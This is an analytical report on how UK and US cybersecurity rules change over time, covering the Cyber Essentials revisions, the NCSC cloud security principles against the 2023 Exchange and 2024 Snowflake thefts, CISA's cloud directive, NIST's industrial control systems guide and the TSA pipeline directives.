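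Version 3.2 took effect two years later, on 28 April 2025. IASME's *What will the changes be to Cyber Essentials and Cyber Essentials Plus* (2024) described the changes as fairly minor and attributed most of them to developments in technology. The NCSC recognised ways of logging in without a password, such as a fingerprint or a physical security key. It widened "home working" to "home and remote working" because people also work from cafes, hotels and trains.

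The NCSC's change of wording from "patches and updates" to "vulnerability fixes" had more practical effect. Software makers sometimes tell customers to fix a flaw by changing a setting or running a short program instead of installing an update, so a firm could install every update on time and still leave such a flaw open. The NCSC defined the new term to include these other fixes and applied the 14-day limit to them.

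IASME also told Plus assessors to check more for themselves. They had to confirm that the audit covered the same equipment as the questionnaire, that any excluded part of the network was properly separated, and that they had calculated the test sample size correctly. Certification bodies had to keep the evidence for as long as the certificate lasted.

### Automatic failure and a second sample in 2026

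Version 3.3, which applies to assessment accounts opened after 26 April 2026, made few changes to the requirements. IASME's *Upcoming Changes to the Cyber Essentials scheme* (2025), a notice of 3 November, describes the changes to the text as minor. They mostly removed ambiguity. Earlier editions did not define a cloud service, but the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026) defines it, roughly, as an online service that runs on shared infrastructure, that a firm uses through an account, and that stores or processes the firm's data. Applicants cannot exclude such a service from the assessment.

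The NCSC also deleted two qualifiers from its description of the devices that the scheme covers. Version 3.2 had referred to "untrusted" devices on the internet and to "user-initiated" connections, so an applicant could have argued that a computer that contacted the internet automatically fell outside the rules. Now any device in the organisation that connects to the internet in either direction is covered unless the applicant excludes that part of its network and justifies the exclusion to the assessor.

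The marking changed much more. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* requirements of 2025 already told applicants to use MFA for every cloud login and to install serious fixes within 14 days. From April 2026, an organisation fails the whole assessment if it does not use MFA on a cloud service that offers it, even if the provider charges extra for the feature. IASME's *Important Update* (2026), published on 12 February, added two more questions that lead to automatic failure, one on late fixes for operating systems, routers and firewalls and the other on late fixes for applications.

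IASME had warned in November that the MFA change could substantially affect many organisations. This implies that many applicants had been passing without MFA on some of their cloud services, three years after it became compulsory. The scheme's reported failure rate, 1.1% in 2025, should therefore be read with caution. It had fallen four years in a row, which could mean that applicants were better prepared, but lenient marking also keeps failures low.

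The Plus audit changed because of a problem IASME found in its own checks. An assessor tests a random sample of an organisation's devices, and if some lack important updates, the organisation can install them and retake the test. A small number of organisations updated only the sampled devices, passed the retest on those same devices, and received certificates while the rest of their computers were still vulnerable. IASME did not publish the number of cases or mention any resulting break-in.

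At a retest, the assessor must now check a new random sample as well as the original one. Suppose a firm has 200 laptops with a missing update, and the assessor tests ten of them. Under the old procedure, the firm could update those ten, pass the retest and leave the other 190 open to attack. Under the new one, the assessor also tests ten of those 190.

| Laptops still without the update, out of the other 190 | Chance that the second sample finds none of them |
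|---|---|
| 190 | 0 |
| 95 | Less than 1 in 1,000 |
| 19 | About 1 in 3 |

A firm that deliberately updates only the tested devices will therefore almost certainly fail. The new sample is much less reliable at finding a few forgotten laptops, and a larger sample would cost the applicant more.

An organisation that fails the retest also loses its basic certificate, which gives firms a strong reason to update every device beforehand. The rule may also discourage firms that are unsure they update devices reliably from applying for Plus, since the basic level involves no device testing.

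IASME closed a related gap by barring organisations from changing their questionnaire answers once the Plus tests begin. A director must also sign a statement accepting responsibility for keeping all the controls in place for the whole year. IASME can't easily check this promise between assessments, but a customer harmed by a supplier's neglect could cite it.

The remaining changes concern what a certificate covers, which has been a persistent problem with large groups of companies. A customer might see a group's certificate and assume it covers the subsidiary holding the customer's data. Organisations must now name every legal entity the assessment covers, and anyone can look up the names online. They must also tell IASME which parts of their infrastructure they left out, but the public can't see this.

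### What the yearly review draws on

IASME says the February 2026 review drew on feedback from across the scheme, findings from breach investigations, and the results of its own audits. The stated reasons for each edition show how differently these sources have influenced the requirements.

| Edition | In force from | Main changes | Documented link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | June 2014 | Five controls and two levels | CESG's analysis of successful attacks, which it did not name |
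| 3.0 | 24 January 2022 | Cloud services, home working, MFA, all serious fixes within 14 days | Microsoft Exchange attacks for the rule on fixes; a rise in password theft for MFA |
| 3.1 | 24 April 2023 | Easier rules on firmware and device locking; new malware section | Feedback from assessors and applicants |
| 3.2 | 28 April 2025 | Fixes other than updates; logins without passwords | No incident or finding; IASME cited changes in technology |
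| 3.3 | 27 April 2026 | Automatic failures; second sample in Plus audits | IASME's audits for the second sample |

Feedback has had the most visible influence. It comes from people who have just tried to meet the requirements or assess someone else against them, so it tends to expose unclear wording and impractical rules, such as the limit on guesses that Samsung phones did not support. Applicants are much less likely to point out that a rule is too weak. Feedback contributed to the stricter rules of 2022, but in 2023, when the NCSC credited feedback for every change, several requirements became easier.

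By contrast, auditors check whether an organisation has done what it declared, and the changes that IASME attributes to audits in 2026 all made the scheme stricter. These changes affected how assessors apply the requirements but not the requirements themselves, so IASME could announce them three months after the new text without revising it again.

The influence of breach investigations is the hardest to judge. IASME lists them among the evidence but does not say whose investigations it uses, how many there are or which changes they have prompted. The Exchange attacks are the only incident it names in explaining the editions since 2022. Breach investigations may have had more influence than this suggests, since victims rarely want publicity. But an outsider cannot tell whether the NCSC made a lack of MFA an automatic failure because certified firms had suffered break-ins without it, or because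 it regards MFA as good practice.

Supporters of the scheme see the survival of the five controls as a sign that CESG chose well. Anne W argues that the basic set has stayed the same because even sophisticated attackers keep exploiting basic weaknesses. But the headings have also lasted partly because the NCSC has put new requirements under them. For example, MFA, probably the most important addition since 2014, is part of user access control. Keeping five headings makes the scheme easy to explain, but it hides how much more applicants now have to do.

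Large organisations have found the stricter rules especially hard to meet, sometimes for legitimate reasons. The NCSC has been testing an alternative called Pathways, which lets them show that other measures give the same protection against common attacks. The 2014 text allowed something similar for any applicant with a sound business reason.

### How long the old text lasts

The notice applicants receive has varied a good deal. The 2022 overhaul took effect only eight weeks after IASME explained it, although the NCSC delayed some requirements for a year or more. IASME gave seven months' notice of the minor changes in version 3.2. For version 3.3, it gave almost six months' notice of the text and the MFA failure rule. In February it announced the automatic failures over late fixes and the second sample, which gave applicants about ten weeks to prepare.

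The full delay is longer than the gap between publication and the official start date. Organisations that opened an assessment account before the start date could still certify under version 3.2 for six months, and those certificates last for 12 months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 November 2025 | IASME publishes version 3.3 |
| 26 April 2026 | Last day to open an account under version 3.2 |
| About 26 October 2026 | Last day to gain a basic certificate under version 3.2 |
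| About 26 October 2027 | The last of those certificates expires |

A customer could therefore accept a valid certificate based on the old text almost two years after the new one appeared. Most organisations will change sooner, because only those that opened an account at the last moment and used the full six months can wait that long. A firm that certified in March 2026, for example, must meet the new requirements by March 2027.

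Plus certificates may last even longer. *Cyber Essentials Changes*, a summary by King, a consultant at the certification company LRQA, says applicants under the old rules get 90 more days to complete the Plus audit. Some could therefore take the audit until late January 2027. If the 12 months run from that audit, the last Plus certificate under version 3.2 will expire in January 2028. Until the last of these audits is over, some organisations can pass a retest by updating only the sampled devices, a practice IASME described publicly in February 2026.

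The delay for a single requirement can be much longer than for an edition. IASME announced compulsory MFA for cloud services in November 2021. Administrators had to use it from January 2022 and all other users from April 2023, but firms without it did not automatically fail until April 2026. Certificates under the old marking can last until October 2027, or a little later for Plus, so a firm that passed without the required MFA could still hold a valid certificate about six years after the announcement.

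## Cloud security principles: a stable list with changing advice beneath it

The NCSC revises Cyber Essentials most years, but its 14 cloud security principles still cover the same subjects, in the same order, as when CESG published them in 2014. The advice beneath them has changed much more.

### What the principles cover

An organisation that rents computing from a cloud company usually can't inspect the company's buildings, vet its staff or read its software. CESG wrote the principles to help public bodies decide which services to trust with OFFICIAL information, the lowest British government classification. In its *Summary of Cloud Security Principles* (2014), CESG expected some services to meet all 14 principles and others only some. In its *Cloud Security Guidance* (2014), it assumed that customers were responsible for any risk they took.

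| | Name in August 2014 | Aim | Current name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data in transit protection | Stop people reading or altering data as it crosses networks | Same |
| 2 | Asset protection and resilience | Protect stored data and equipment from theft, loss, damage and seizure | Same |
| 3 | Separation between consumers | Stop one customer from affecting another's data or service | Separation between customers |
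| 4 | Governance framework | Direct and coordinate the provider's security | Same |
| 5 | Operational security | Control changes, fix flaws, detect attacks and handle incidents | Same |
| 6 | Personnel security | Screen and train the provider's staff | Same |
| 7 | Secure development | Design the service to resist threats | Same |
| 8 | Supply chain security | Make sure the provider's suppliers support the other principles | Same |
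| 9 | Secure consumer management | Give customers the tools to manage their service safely | Secure user management |
| 10 | Identity and authentication | Admit only people who have proved their identity and have permission | Same |
| 11 | External interface protection | Defend the points where outsiders can connect | Same |
| 12 | Secure service administration | Protect the systems the provider's administrators use | Same |
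| 13 | Audit information provision to consumers | Give customers records of access to their service and data | Audit information and alerting for customers |
| 14 | Secure use of the service by the consumer | Make sure the customer's own use of the service is safe | Secure use of the service |

CESG's *Implementing the Cloud Security Principles* (2014) set out each principle in three layers: a short description, objectives and a list of approaches. The description of Principle 10 said that only authenticated and authorised people should reach the service. Its objective was that customers should have "sufficient confidence" in the access controls, and its approaches ranged from a second login step to an ordinary password.

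CESG put a warning symbol, (!), beside approaches that left a particularly high risk. Both password-only approaches had one, even where the service made users choose strong passwords. CESG did not forbid either approach, so a department could still buy a password-only service if it accepted the risk.

CESG also described the kinds of evidence a provider might offer, such as its own word, a contract, a certificate or an independent test. It was sceptical about certificates because an auditor might confirm that a control or policy existed without checking that it worked, and a certificate might not cover the part of the service the customer cared about.

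### What changed between 2014 and 2026

CESG published a first version of the principles on 23 April 2014 and replaced it on 14 August, after feedback. The next major overhaul came almost eight years later, in May 2022, though the NCSC made smaller edits in between. By September 2021, according to Knowledge Hub's *Cloud Security Principles*, the NCSC had replaced "consumers" with "users" in the principles' names. GRC Solutions' *Guidance for conducting your due diligence when outsourcing to a Cloud service* has "customers" in two of the names.

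Most of these changes are cosmetic, but Principles 13 and 14 changed in substance. Principle 13 used to cover only records, which a customer had to search for signs of an attack, but it now covers alerts too. Principle 14 was about the customer's responsibilities in 2014, and Nexor's *Cloud security principles* shows that it still was in 2018. Under the current version, as given in Compare the Cloud's *NCSC Cloud Security Principles 2025*, the provider should make it easy for customers to protect their data.

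The advice under Principle 1 shows how the lower layers changed. The three objectives are almost the same as in 2014: protect data on its way to the service, inside the service, and between the service and other services. But Risk Ledger's *Understanding the NCSC Cloud Security Principles* quotes a newer list of features to prefer in a provider, such as encrypting all customer data in transit by default. In 2014 CESG named version 1.2 of TLS, the standard method of encrypting web traffic, and put a warning symbol beside anything older. The newer list refers to "the latest industry standard", which won't go out of date but leaves buyers to find out what the latest standard is.

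The May 2022 overhaul combined two frameworks in one collection, the full set of principles and a "lightweight" method for small organisations and for larger ones that don't put sensitive data in the service. Before this, a ten-person charity choosing an online calendar might have faced a method designed for government departments.

According to Wired-Gov's *Organisations offered streamlined guidance to help them move to the cloud* (2022), the NCSC also advised customers to choose providers that make security easy and to leave as much of the work to them as practical. It wanted services to be secure by default, including by enforcing MFA. The NCSC said it overhauled the guidance because use of cloud services was growing, and it named no incident. Computer Weekly's *CyberUK 22* offered its own explanation for the new emphasis on vetting providers, connecting it with growing awareness of supply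 chain attacks.

The NCSC has since added advice for customers on using online software and cloud platforms. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes guidance on secure use of cloud* quotes Jamie H, an NCSC researcher, who wrote that "most security incidents we see in the cloud boil down to configuration issues", meaning that the customer had usually set the service up badly. The advice therefore has a documented link to the NCSC's experience of incidents in general, though not to any particular one. HTN also quotes the NCSC as identifying poor control over who can log in, and what they can do, as one of the most common problems in online software.

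Later additions concern the accounts and connections that administrators use. The NCSC's *Protecting how you administer cloud services* announced new advice on access to critical components and on emergency access when the normal route fails. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases Cloud Management Security Guidance* reported advice on protecting older remote-control connections, which attackers look for on the internet. The NCSC also had the consultancy CGI test tools that look for unsafe cloud settings and, according to CGI's *Evaluation of cloud security tools for the NCSC*, hoped to publish advice based on the results.

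In July 2026 NCSC's *Cloud security guidance* still offered the principles, the lightweight framework and the advice for customers as one collection.

### The theft of US officials' email in 2023

When a user logs in to an online email service, the provider issues a token, a digitally signed pass that the mail system accepts as proof of identity. Anyone who has the signing key can make a valid token for any user. In May and June 2023 a Chinese espionage group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen Microsoft key to read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

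The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) counted 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals among the victims, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The Board found two errors that made the stolen key so powerful. First, Microsoft failed to retire the key on time. It had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it was still replacing consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. It had no system to warn staff that a key was too old. Second, a flaw in Microsoft's software let the key, which should have worked only for consumer email, open business and government accounts as well. This gave the attackers access to almost any Exchange Online mailbox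 in the world.

Customers could not have prevented the theft by choosing better settings, because the attackers did not need to log in. The Board found that other large cloud companies had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack.

The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June because it had written its own alert for unusual activity in its email access records. Only customers who paid for Microsoft's premium logging service could see these records, which showed each time someone opened an email. The Commerce Department, another victim, learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June.

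Principle 10 already covered the break-in, since the attackers had no permission to access the service. In 2014 CESG had warned that if an attacker compromised the system that identifies users, every service relying on it would be open to them. But the guidance did not mention the keys that sign login tokens or how often to replace them. A buyer who followed it would have asked Microsoft how users logged in, and would probably not have learned that a signing key was seven years old.

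Principle 13 covered the missing records, but only weakly. Its 2014 objectives were that customers should know what records they would get and be confident that these would meet their needs. CESG did not expect providers to supply records free of charge. It listed providing no records at all as one approach, which it criticised but did not mark with the warning symbol.

The Board recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum standard of logging by default at no extra charge, and that NIST take more account of incidents when writing its standards. Microsoft had already agreed, following talks with CISA, to give customers more logs without charge. It announced this on 19 July 2023, eight days after it disclosed the theft.

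Microsoft notified 63 prominent people in the UK that the attackers had targeted or compromised their accounts, and the NCSC briefed the most sensitive victims itself. Even so, no change to the principles has a documented link to the theft. The NCSC probably added alerts to Principle 13 in the 2022 overhaul, before the theft.

### The thefts from Snowflake customers in 2024

Snowflake sells cloud databases that companies use to store and analyse data. In the spring of 2024 criminals stole data from many of its customers, including Ticketmaster, the bank Santander and the telephone company AT&T. The data stolen from AT&T included records of several months of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers.

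Mandiant, a security company that helped investigate, reported that it and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected. The attackers had logged in with customers' passwords, which malware had stolen from users' computers, in some cases years earlier. Mandiant found no evidence that the attackers had broken into Snowflake's own systems. The affected accounts did not use MFA, some of the passwords had not changed since the theft, and the customers had not limited the networks from which people could log in.

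CESG had described this attack ten years earlier. Under Principle 10 it warned that passwords were "susceptible to compromise through phishing or malware on end user devices" and that, without a second login step, an attacker could use stolen passwords later. It added that a stolen password is less useful if people can reach the service only from a private network. The later Cyber Essentials rule on MFA covered the same weakness, but only for organisations that wanted a certificate.

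Under the 2014 version of Principle 14, the customer was mainly responsible for acting on the warning. Snowflake offered MFA, but users had to enrol themselves, and administrators had no built-in way to require everyone to enrol until July 2024. The NCSC's 2022 advice that services should enforce MFA by default would have put more of the responsibility on Snowflake. From October 2024, the company required MFA by default for people using newly created accounts.

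No documented link exists between the Snowflake thefts and any change to the principles either. The NCSC may have seen no need for a change, since its text already contained the right advice. Most publicly named victims were American companies with little reason to follow British guidance, so the thefts are poor evidence of whether organisations that follow it are safer.

### An American order with automatic checks

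The United States has taken a stricter approach for its civilian agencies. On 17 December 2024 CISA (2024) issued Binding Operational Directive 25-01, which requires them to use particular security settings in their cloud services. CISA publishes these settings in documents called baselines, which contain both recommended and mandatory settings. When CISA issued the directive, it had a final baseline only for Microsoft 365, the package that includes Exchange Online.

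CISA's *BOD 25-01* gave agencies about six months to comply. They had until 21 February 2025 to list their tenants (their own areas within a cloud service), until 25 April to install CISA's checking tools, and until 20 June to apply every mandatory setting.

ScubaGear, the tool for Microsoft 365, compares a tenant's settings with the baseline and marks each mandatory one that fails. According to the implementation guidance for *BOD 25-01*, CISA prefers to run the scans itself and collect the results automatically. Agencies can also upload their results every quarter. A senior official can accept the risk of departing from a mandatory setting, but the agency must explain the exception to CISA.

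Two features help keep the rules current. CISA can change the mandatory settings by updating a website, with a deadline for each change, without issuing a new directive. Any baseline it does not update within a year automatically ceases to apply. The British principles have no expiry date, so the fact that they are still published doesn't prove that anyone has recently decided they are still right.

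CISA said it issued the directive because badly configured cloud services had led to "actual compromises" in recent incidents, but it did not name any. CyberScoop's *CISA delivers new directive to agencies on securing cloud environments* reported that the baselines followed pilots with 13 agencies and continued a strategy that began after SolarWinds. The directive and the NCSC's advice for customers each have a documented link to a class of incidents, but the directive is much easier to enforce.

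Even so, it would have prevented neither theft. Agencies' settings could not have stopped Storm-0558 from using Microsoft's signing key, and the first baseline did not cover Snowflake.

### Can a general principle fail?

One argument for keeping the principles general is that the details beneath them have aged quickly. In 2014 CESG accepted text-message codes as a second login step and gave them no warning symbol, though criminals can intercept them. It recommended that providers fix critical flaws within 14 days, but attacks now often begin sooner. It also discussed at length the Public Services Network, a private government network that ministers have since decided to phase out. If CESG had put those details into the principles, the NCSC would have had to rewrite the list several times.

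A stable list also lets other organisations build on it. The Ministry of Defence's *Cloud Security Control Requirements* requires British defence suppliers to give the ministry written evidence that their cloud services align with the principles. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Security Standard Cloud Computing* sets compulsory rules under headings that closely resemble the principles' names. Replacing or renumbering the list would force departments like these to revise their own documents.

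The main objection to general principles is that they are hard to fail, and so hard to test. Many of CESG's objectives depended on the customer having "sufficient confidence", so the same service could satisfy one department and not another. *Cloud security*, a page of advice for British government teams, tells them to check whether they can meet a principle themselves if a provider can't. This is reasonable, but it makes a provider's failure harder to see. Amazon Web Services has matched the principles to automatic checks on customers' settings, but its *Operational Best Practices for NCSC Cloud Security Principles* states that passing the checks does not guarantee compliance.

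Cyber Essentials has pass marks and audits, which is how IASME discovered that some firms were updating only the computers its assessors had sampled. There is no central record of which providers meet the cloud security principles, so when the NCSC revises them, it can't easily find out which principles providers misunderstand or evade. The list may have lasted partly because nobody collects the evidence that would show what is wrong with it.

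Specific rules, however, cover only what their writers thought to include. An agency could have passed every check in CISA's Microsoft 365 baseline and still had its email read by someone using a stolen signing key.

The two thefts suggest that the lack of firm rules beneath the list was a bigger weakness than the list itself. Requiring MFA for every Snowflake user would probably have stopped most of the 2024 thefts. To prevent the Exchange theft, a rule would have had to bind the provider. The Board concluded that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys. Principle 10 is too general to specify when a provider should replace a key, and CISA's directive applies to agencies rather than providers. The Board therefore recommended that the government update its cloud approval programme, FedRAMP, and create a way to re-examine an approved service after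 a serious incident.

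## Industrial control systems: a slow reference guide and fast emergency orders

CISA can revise its required cloud settings by editing a website, because agencies can usually apply a new setting to an email service without interrupting anyone's work. The owner of a power station or a pipeline may have to shut it down to make a change. American authorities have issued guidance and orders to these owners at different speeds. NIST has published four final editions of its reference guide, SP 800-82, since 2011, the latest after a gap of more than eight years. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security as well as airport screening, issued a binding order less than three weeks after criminals attacked a pipeline company.

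### How ordinary security advice can cause accidents

An industrial control system (ICS) combines sensors, controllers and operators' screens. On a gas pipeline, a sensor might measure the pressure, and a controller (a small, rugged computer) might open a valve in response. An operator in a distant control room can watch and intervene.

*Guide to Industrial Control Systems (ICS) Security* (Stouffer, Falco and Scarfone, 2011), the first final edition of SP 800-82, explained why owners can't protect control equipment as they would an office network. Office computers last three to five years, but control equipment often lasts 15 to 20 years or longer, so a controller can keep working for years after its maker stops fixing its flaws. Many controllers also lack the computing power for modern security features, and some suppliers' contracts forbid customers from installing other companies' security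 software.

Offices routinely restart computers to fix problems, but a refinery runs continuously, so its owner must plan any stoppage days or weeks ahead. Both the supplier and the owner must also test a software update before installation. A firm with such equipment would struggle to meet the Cyber Essentials requirement to install every serious fix within 14 days.

Safety can conflict with security too. An office computer that locks after several wrong passwords is a nuisance, but the same lockout on a control room screen could stop an operator from closing a valve in an emergency. Stouffer and colleagues wrote that password checks must not hamper emergency actions.

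In the 2023 edition, NIST described several accidents caused directly by security measures. In one factory, a ping sweep, which contacts every address on a network to find which devices answer, made a nine-foot robotic arm on standby swing through 180 degrees. Another sweep froze a system that made computer chips and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. A consultant testing a gas utility's office network strayed into its control system and locked it up, so the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

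Routine updates have done even more damage. At NASA, a security patch and the restart that followed made a large engineering oven malfunction. The resulting fire destroyed spacecraft hardware, and nobody discovered it for three and a half hours because the restart had also interfered with the alarm. In 2008, an update to one Windows computer forced the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia into a 48-hour emergency shutdown. When the computer restarted, it reset data on the control system, and the safety systems responded to the missing data as if the cooling water had fallen.

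NIST's advice on updates is therefore full of conditions. Owners should never use a live system for testing. They may wait for the next planned stoppage to install a fix, as long as they consider other protection in the meantime. They may also need to deal first with equipment exposed to the internet. An assessor would find these conditions much harder to check than a 14-day limit.

Isolation used to make many of these protections unnecessary, and some owners kept relying on it after their systems were no longer isolated. Stouffer and colleagues described an unnamed energy organisation where managers of most business units believed that their control systems were not connected to the corporate network. An audit found that most of the systems were connected.

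### Four editions in twelve years

NIST released the first draft of SP 800-82 in 2006 and the final text almost five years later, after three rounds of public comment. By then people had downloaded the drafts more than a million times, according to NIST's announcement, *Final version of industrial control systems security guide published* (2011), and industry publications already referred to the guide.

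| Edition | Date | Time since the previous final edition |
|---|---|---|
| First final edition | June 2011 | – |
| Revision 1 | 14 May 2013 | 23 months |
| Revision 2 | 3 June 2015 | Almost 25 months |
| Revision 3 | 28 September 2023 | Almost 100 months |
| Revision 4 | Not yet final | 38 months by early December 2026 |

NIST published two drafts of Revision 2, one in May 2014, as its *Guide to Industrial Control Systems (ICS) Security* (2014) records, and another in February 2015. It approved the final text less than 13 months after the first draft. The main addition was an "overlay", which adapts SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to industrial equipment. For each control, the overlay helps a chemical company or a carmaker decide whether to apply it as written or change it.

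The overlay made the guide more useful, but it also tied the guide to NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53. NIST published Revision 5 of the catalogue in 2020 but did not update the overlay to match until 2023. NIST has not explained the gap of more than eight years between Revisions 2 and 3 of the guide. One plausible reason is that it waited for the new catalogue before revising the guide.

SecurityWeek's *NIST Publishes Final Version of 800-82r3 OT Security Guide* dates the first draft of Revision 3 to April 2021, but that text was probably only a call for comments, since NIST labels the version of 26 April 2022 the initial public draft. Comments closed on 1 July 2022, and NIST published the final edition on 28 September 2023. The revision took 17 months from draft to final text, with just over two months for public comment and almost 15 for NIST to finish. Counting from April 2021, it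 took about 29 months.

Revision 3 widened the subject from industrial control systems to operational technology, which also includes systems that run buildings and control entry to them. It has 316 pages, about twice as many as the 2011 edition. It applies version 1.1 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST replaced five months after the guide came out. In July 2024 NIST noted on the guide's web page that it had identified some potential updates, but that these were not official changes and might have to wait for a correction or a new edition.

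Comments on the September 2026 draft of Revision 4 closed on 30 November. The final text will appear in early 2028 if NIST again takes almost 15 months after the comment period, but it could be ready by spring 2027 if NIST takes less than four months, as it did after the last draft of Revision 2.

### The attacks that the editions describe

Four sets of attacks have shaped public discussion of industrial security since 2010. The worm Stuxnet, discovered in July 2010, spread widely among Windows computers but damaged only the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Attackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in December 2015 and again a year later. In 2017 malware called Triton attacked a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety system, which is designed to shut the plant down before an accident. In May 2021 ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to close the largest fuel pipeline in the United States.

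| Attack | Public disclosure | First final edition to describe it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | July 2010 | June 2011 | 11 months |
| Ukrainian grid, first attack | December 2015 | September 2023 | 7 years 9 months |
| Ukrainian grid, second attack | December 2016 | September 2023 | 6 years 9 months |
| Triton | December 2017 | September 2023 | 5 years 9 months |
| Colonial Pipeline | May 2021 | September 2023 | 2 years 5 months |

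The 2011 edition included Stuxnet because NIST was about to finish that edition. Stouffer and colleagues described Stuxnet in two sentences, without mentioning Iran, and referred readers to Wikipedia for more. The edition's count of known industrial incidents stopped at June 2006.

Route Fifty's *How to avoid a Stuxnet of your own* (2011) presented the guide as a way to protect against attacks like Stuxnet. The guide did not begin as a response to the worm, since NIST had written the first draft four years before Stuxnet was discovered. NIST's announcement of the final edition did not mention Stuxnet. It cited NIST's legal duty to write standards for federal agencies, and the lead author, Keith Stouffer, spoke of the risks of the "smart" electricity grid.

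The 2013 and 2015 editions were published before the other attacks. As a result, the main American guide to industrial security did not mention the first blackout in Ukraine for almost eight years after it happened.

When NIST did describe the Ukrainian attacks, it included details that matter to engineers. In 2015 the attackers remotely operated circuit breakers at more than 50 substations, and more than 225,000 customers lost power. They also erased files on operators' computers and corrupted the software inside devices that linked the substations to the network. The 2016 attack cut power to the customers of one substation near Kyiv for about an hour. NIST called the malware used in 2016 the first known to have been designed specifically to attack a power grid.

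According to NIST's account, the Triton attack came to light because the plant's safety system had three processors that checked one another. When they detected that their code no longer matched, they shut the plant down safely. The attackers had tampered with the system that protected against explosions and toxic leaks, but its design limited the harm.

The Colonial entry was out of date when NIST published it, more than two years after the attack. According to the entry, attackers got in through an old remote-access account, ransomware encrypted the company's office systems, and the company closed the pipeline to contain the damage. NIST added that the investigation was "ongoing" and that there was no evidence so far of a direct effect on the control systems. Its sources included Senate testimony from June 2021.

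The guide's list of deliberate attacks grew from three in the 2011 edition to 16 in the 2023 edition. The 2023 list starts with a magician who sent rude messages during a demonstration of Marconi's radio in 1903. NIST calls the list a limited selection, so it can't show how fast attacks are increasing. Its headings are also loose, since NIST put an American energy company's $10 million fine for breaking security rules under "accidental events".

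Leaving out recent attacks probably harmed the guide's advice less than the delays in updating it suggest. The 2011 edition already included an invented case in which an intruder dials into the equipment that controls circuit breakers, guesses the passwords and causes blackouts, four years before attackers remotely operated breakers in Ukraine. It also listed interference with safety systems as a possible incident, six years before Triton. A full chapter covered separating control networks from corporate ones, and Colonial was worried about weak separation between the two. Real cases are still better at persuading a company's directors to pay for protection, and for eight years NIST's guide had no recent ones.

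None of the four sets of attacks has a documented link to a revision of the guide. NIST's list of changes for Revision 3 includes updated threats and vulnerabilities but doesn't cite any incident as a reason. If NIST started the revision in April 2021, as SecurityWeek reported, it did so shortly before the attack on Colonial.

### Splitting the guide by how fast its parts age

Much of what Stouffer and colleagues wrote about control systems in 2011, such as their long life and the need to plan stoppages, is still true. Their incident count was already five years old when the guide came out. NIST has kept the lasting advice and the incident data in one document, so it could update the incidents in the final text only by finishing a new edition of the whole guide.

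In its January 2026 call for comments, NIST proposed moving several parts out of the guide. The appendices on threats and incidents, organisations working in the field, and security tools would become "dynamic web resources", which NIST could update at any time. The overlay would become a separate document. NIST asked the public whether these changes would make the guide easier to read.

The overlay might benefit most from being a separate document, because NIST could update it to match a new edition of SP 800-53 without first revising 300 pages on other subjects. The list of organisations also suits a web page, because NIST took the descriptions largely from the organisations' own websites and warned readers that it had not verified them.

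Publishing incidents on a web page removes only one cause of delay. In the 17 months between the draft and final text of Revision 3, NIST did not correct its statement that the Colonial investigation was ongoing. Somebody has to be responsible for checking the page, and a web page that nobody checks is harder to recognise as old than a book with a date on its cover. CISA's cloud baselines cease to apply if CISA does not update them within a year, and NIST could similarly put a review date on each incident.

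Web pages also lack some of the protection that editions provide. The public can comment on a draft edition before NIST makes it final, but consulting on every change to a dynamic page would defeat its purpose. A contract can cite Revision 3, and both parties will know which text it means. If NIST edits a page without keeping the old versions, a company may be unable to prove what the page advised when the company designed its plant. A dated list of changes would solve most of this.

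The split could also make the advice less convincing. An engineer who wonders why the guide treats software updates so cautiously can now read about the NASA fire in an appendix. If that account moves to a website, the guide will need to link to it wherever it is relevant. NIST can still change the arrangement before it issues the final text.

### Two orders in ten weeks

Before 2021, TSA had only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines. It did not track which companies followed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline found ransomware on its systems and closed 5,500 miles of pipeline for about a week.

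The law allows TSA to issue a security directive without first consulting the public if it decides that transport security requires immediate action. TSA issued one on 26 May, 18 days after Colonial disclosed the attack. A government oversight board confirmed the directive on 3 July, five weeks after it took effect.

DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) stated that TSA issued the May directive in response to the Colonial attack. The directive had three main requirements. Operators of critical pipelines had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours and appoint a coordinator whom TSA and CISA could reach at any hour. They also had to compare their security with recommended practice, identify the gaps, and plan when to close them.

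TSA issued a further directive on 19 July, ten weeks after the attack. It went well beyond reporting and planning, requiring operators to adopt specific protections against ransomware and other intrusions, prepare a recovery plan and review the design of their networks. TSA's *DHS announces new cybersecurity requirements for critical pipeline owners and operators* (2021) attributed this directive to "the ongoing cybersecurity threat to pipeline systems", a broader reason than the attack on Colonial.

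ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators* reported that industry groups objected that the rules ignored how differently pipelines operate and use technology. Suppose a rule requires a second login step on every controller. An operator with new equipment could turn the feature on, but one whose 15-year-old controllers don't support it would have to replace them. Putting a guarded gateway in front of the old controllers might give more protection for less money, but the rule would give the operator no credit for it. NIST had warned in 2011 that old control equipment often lacks ordinary security features.

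### From prescribed measures to outcomes

TSA rewrote the July directive a year later. The Record's *TSA renews guidelines for pipelines* reports that backlash from operators had forced the agency to give companies more flexibility. The new version, which TSA (2022) announced on 21 July 2022, drew on extensive advice from industry and other agencies, including CISA. TSA described the new requirements as "performance-based". They set out what an operator must achieve and let it choose the method.

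Operators must divide their networks so that the control systems can keep running safely if attackers get into the office systems, and vice versa. This required outcome corresponds closely to the weakness that the Colonial attack exposed. Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary by an industrial security company, lists other required outcomes, such as identifying the most critical systems, keeping unauthorised people out of them and monitoring them continuously.

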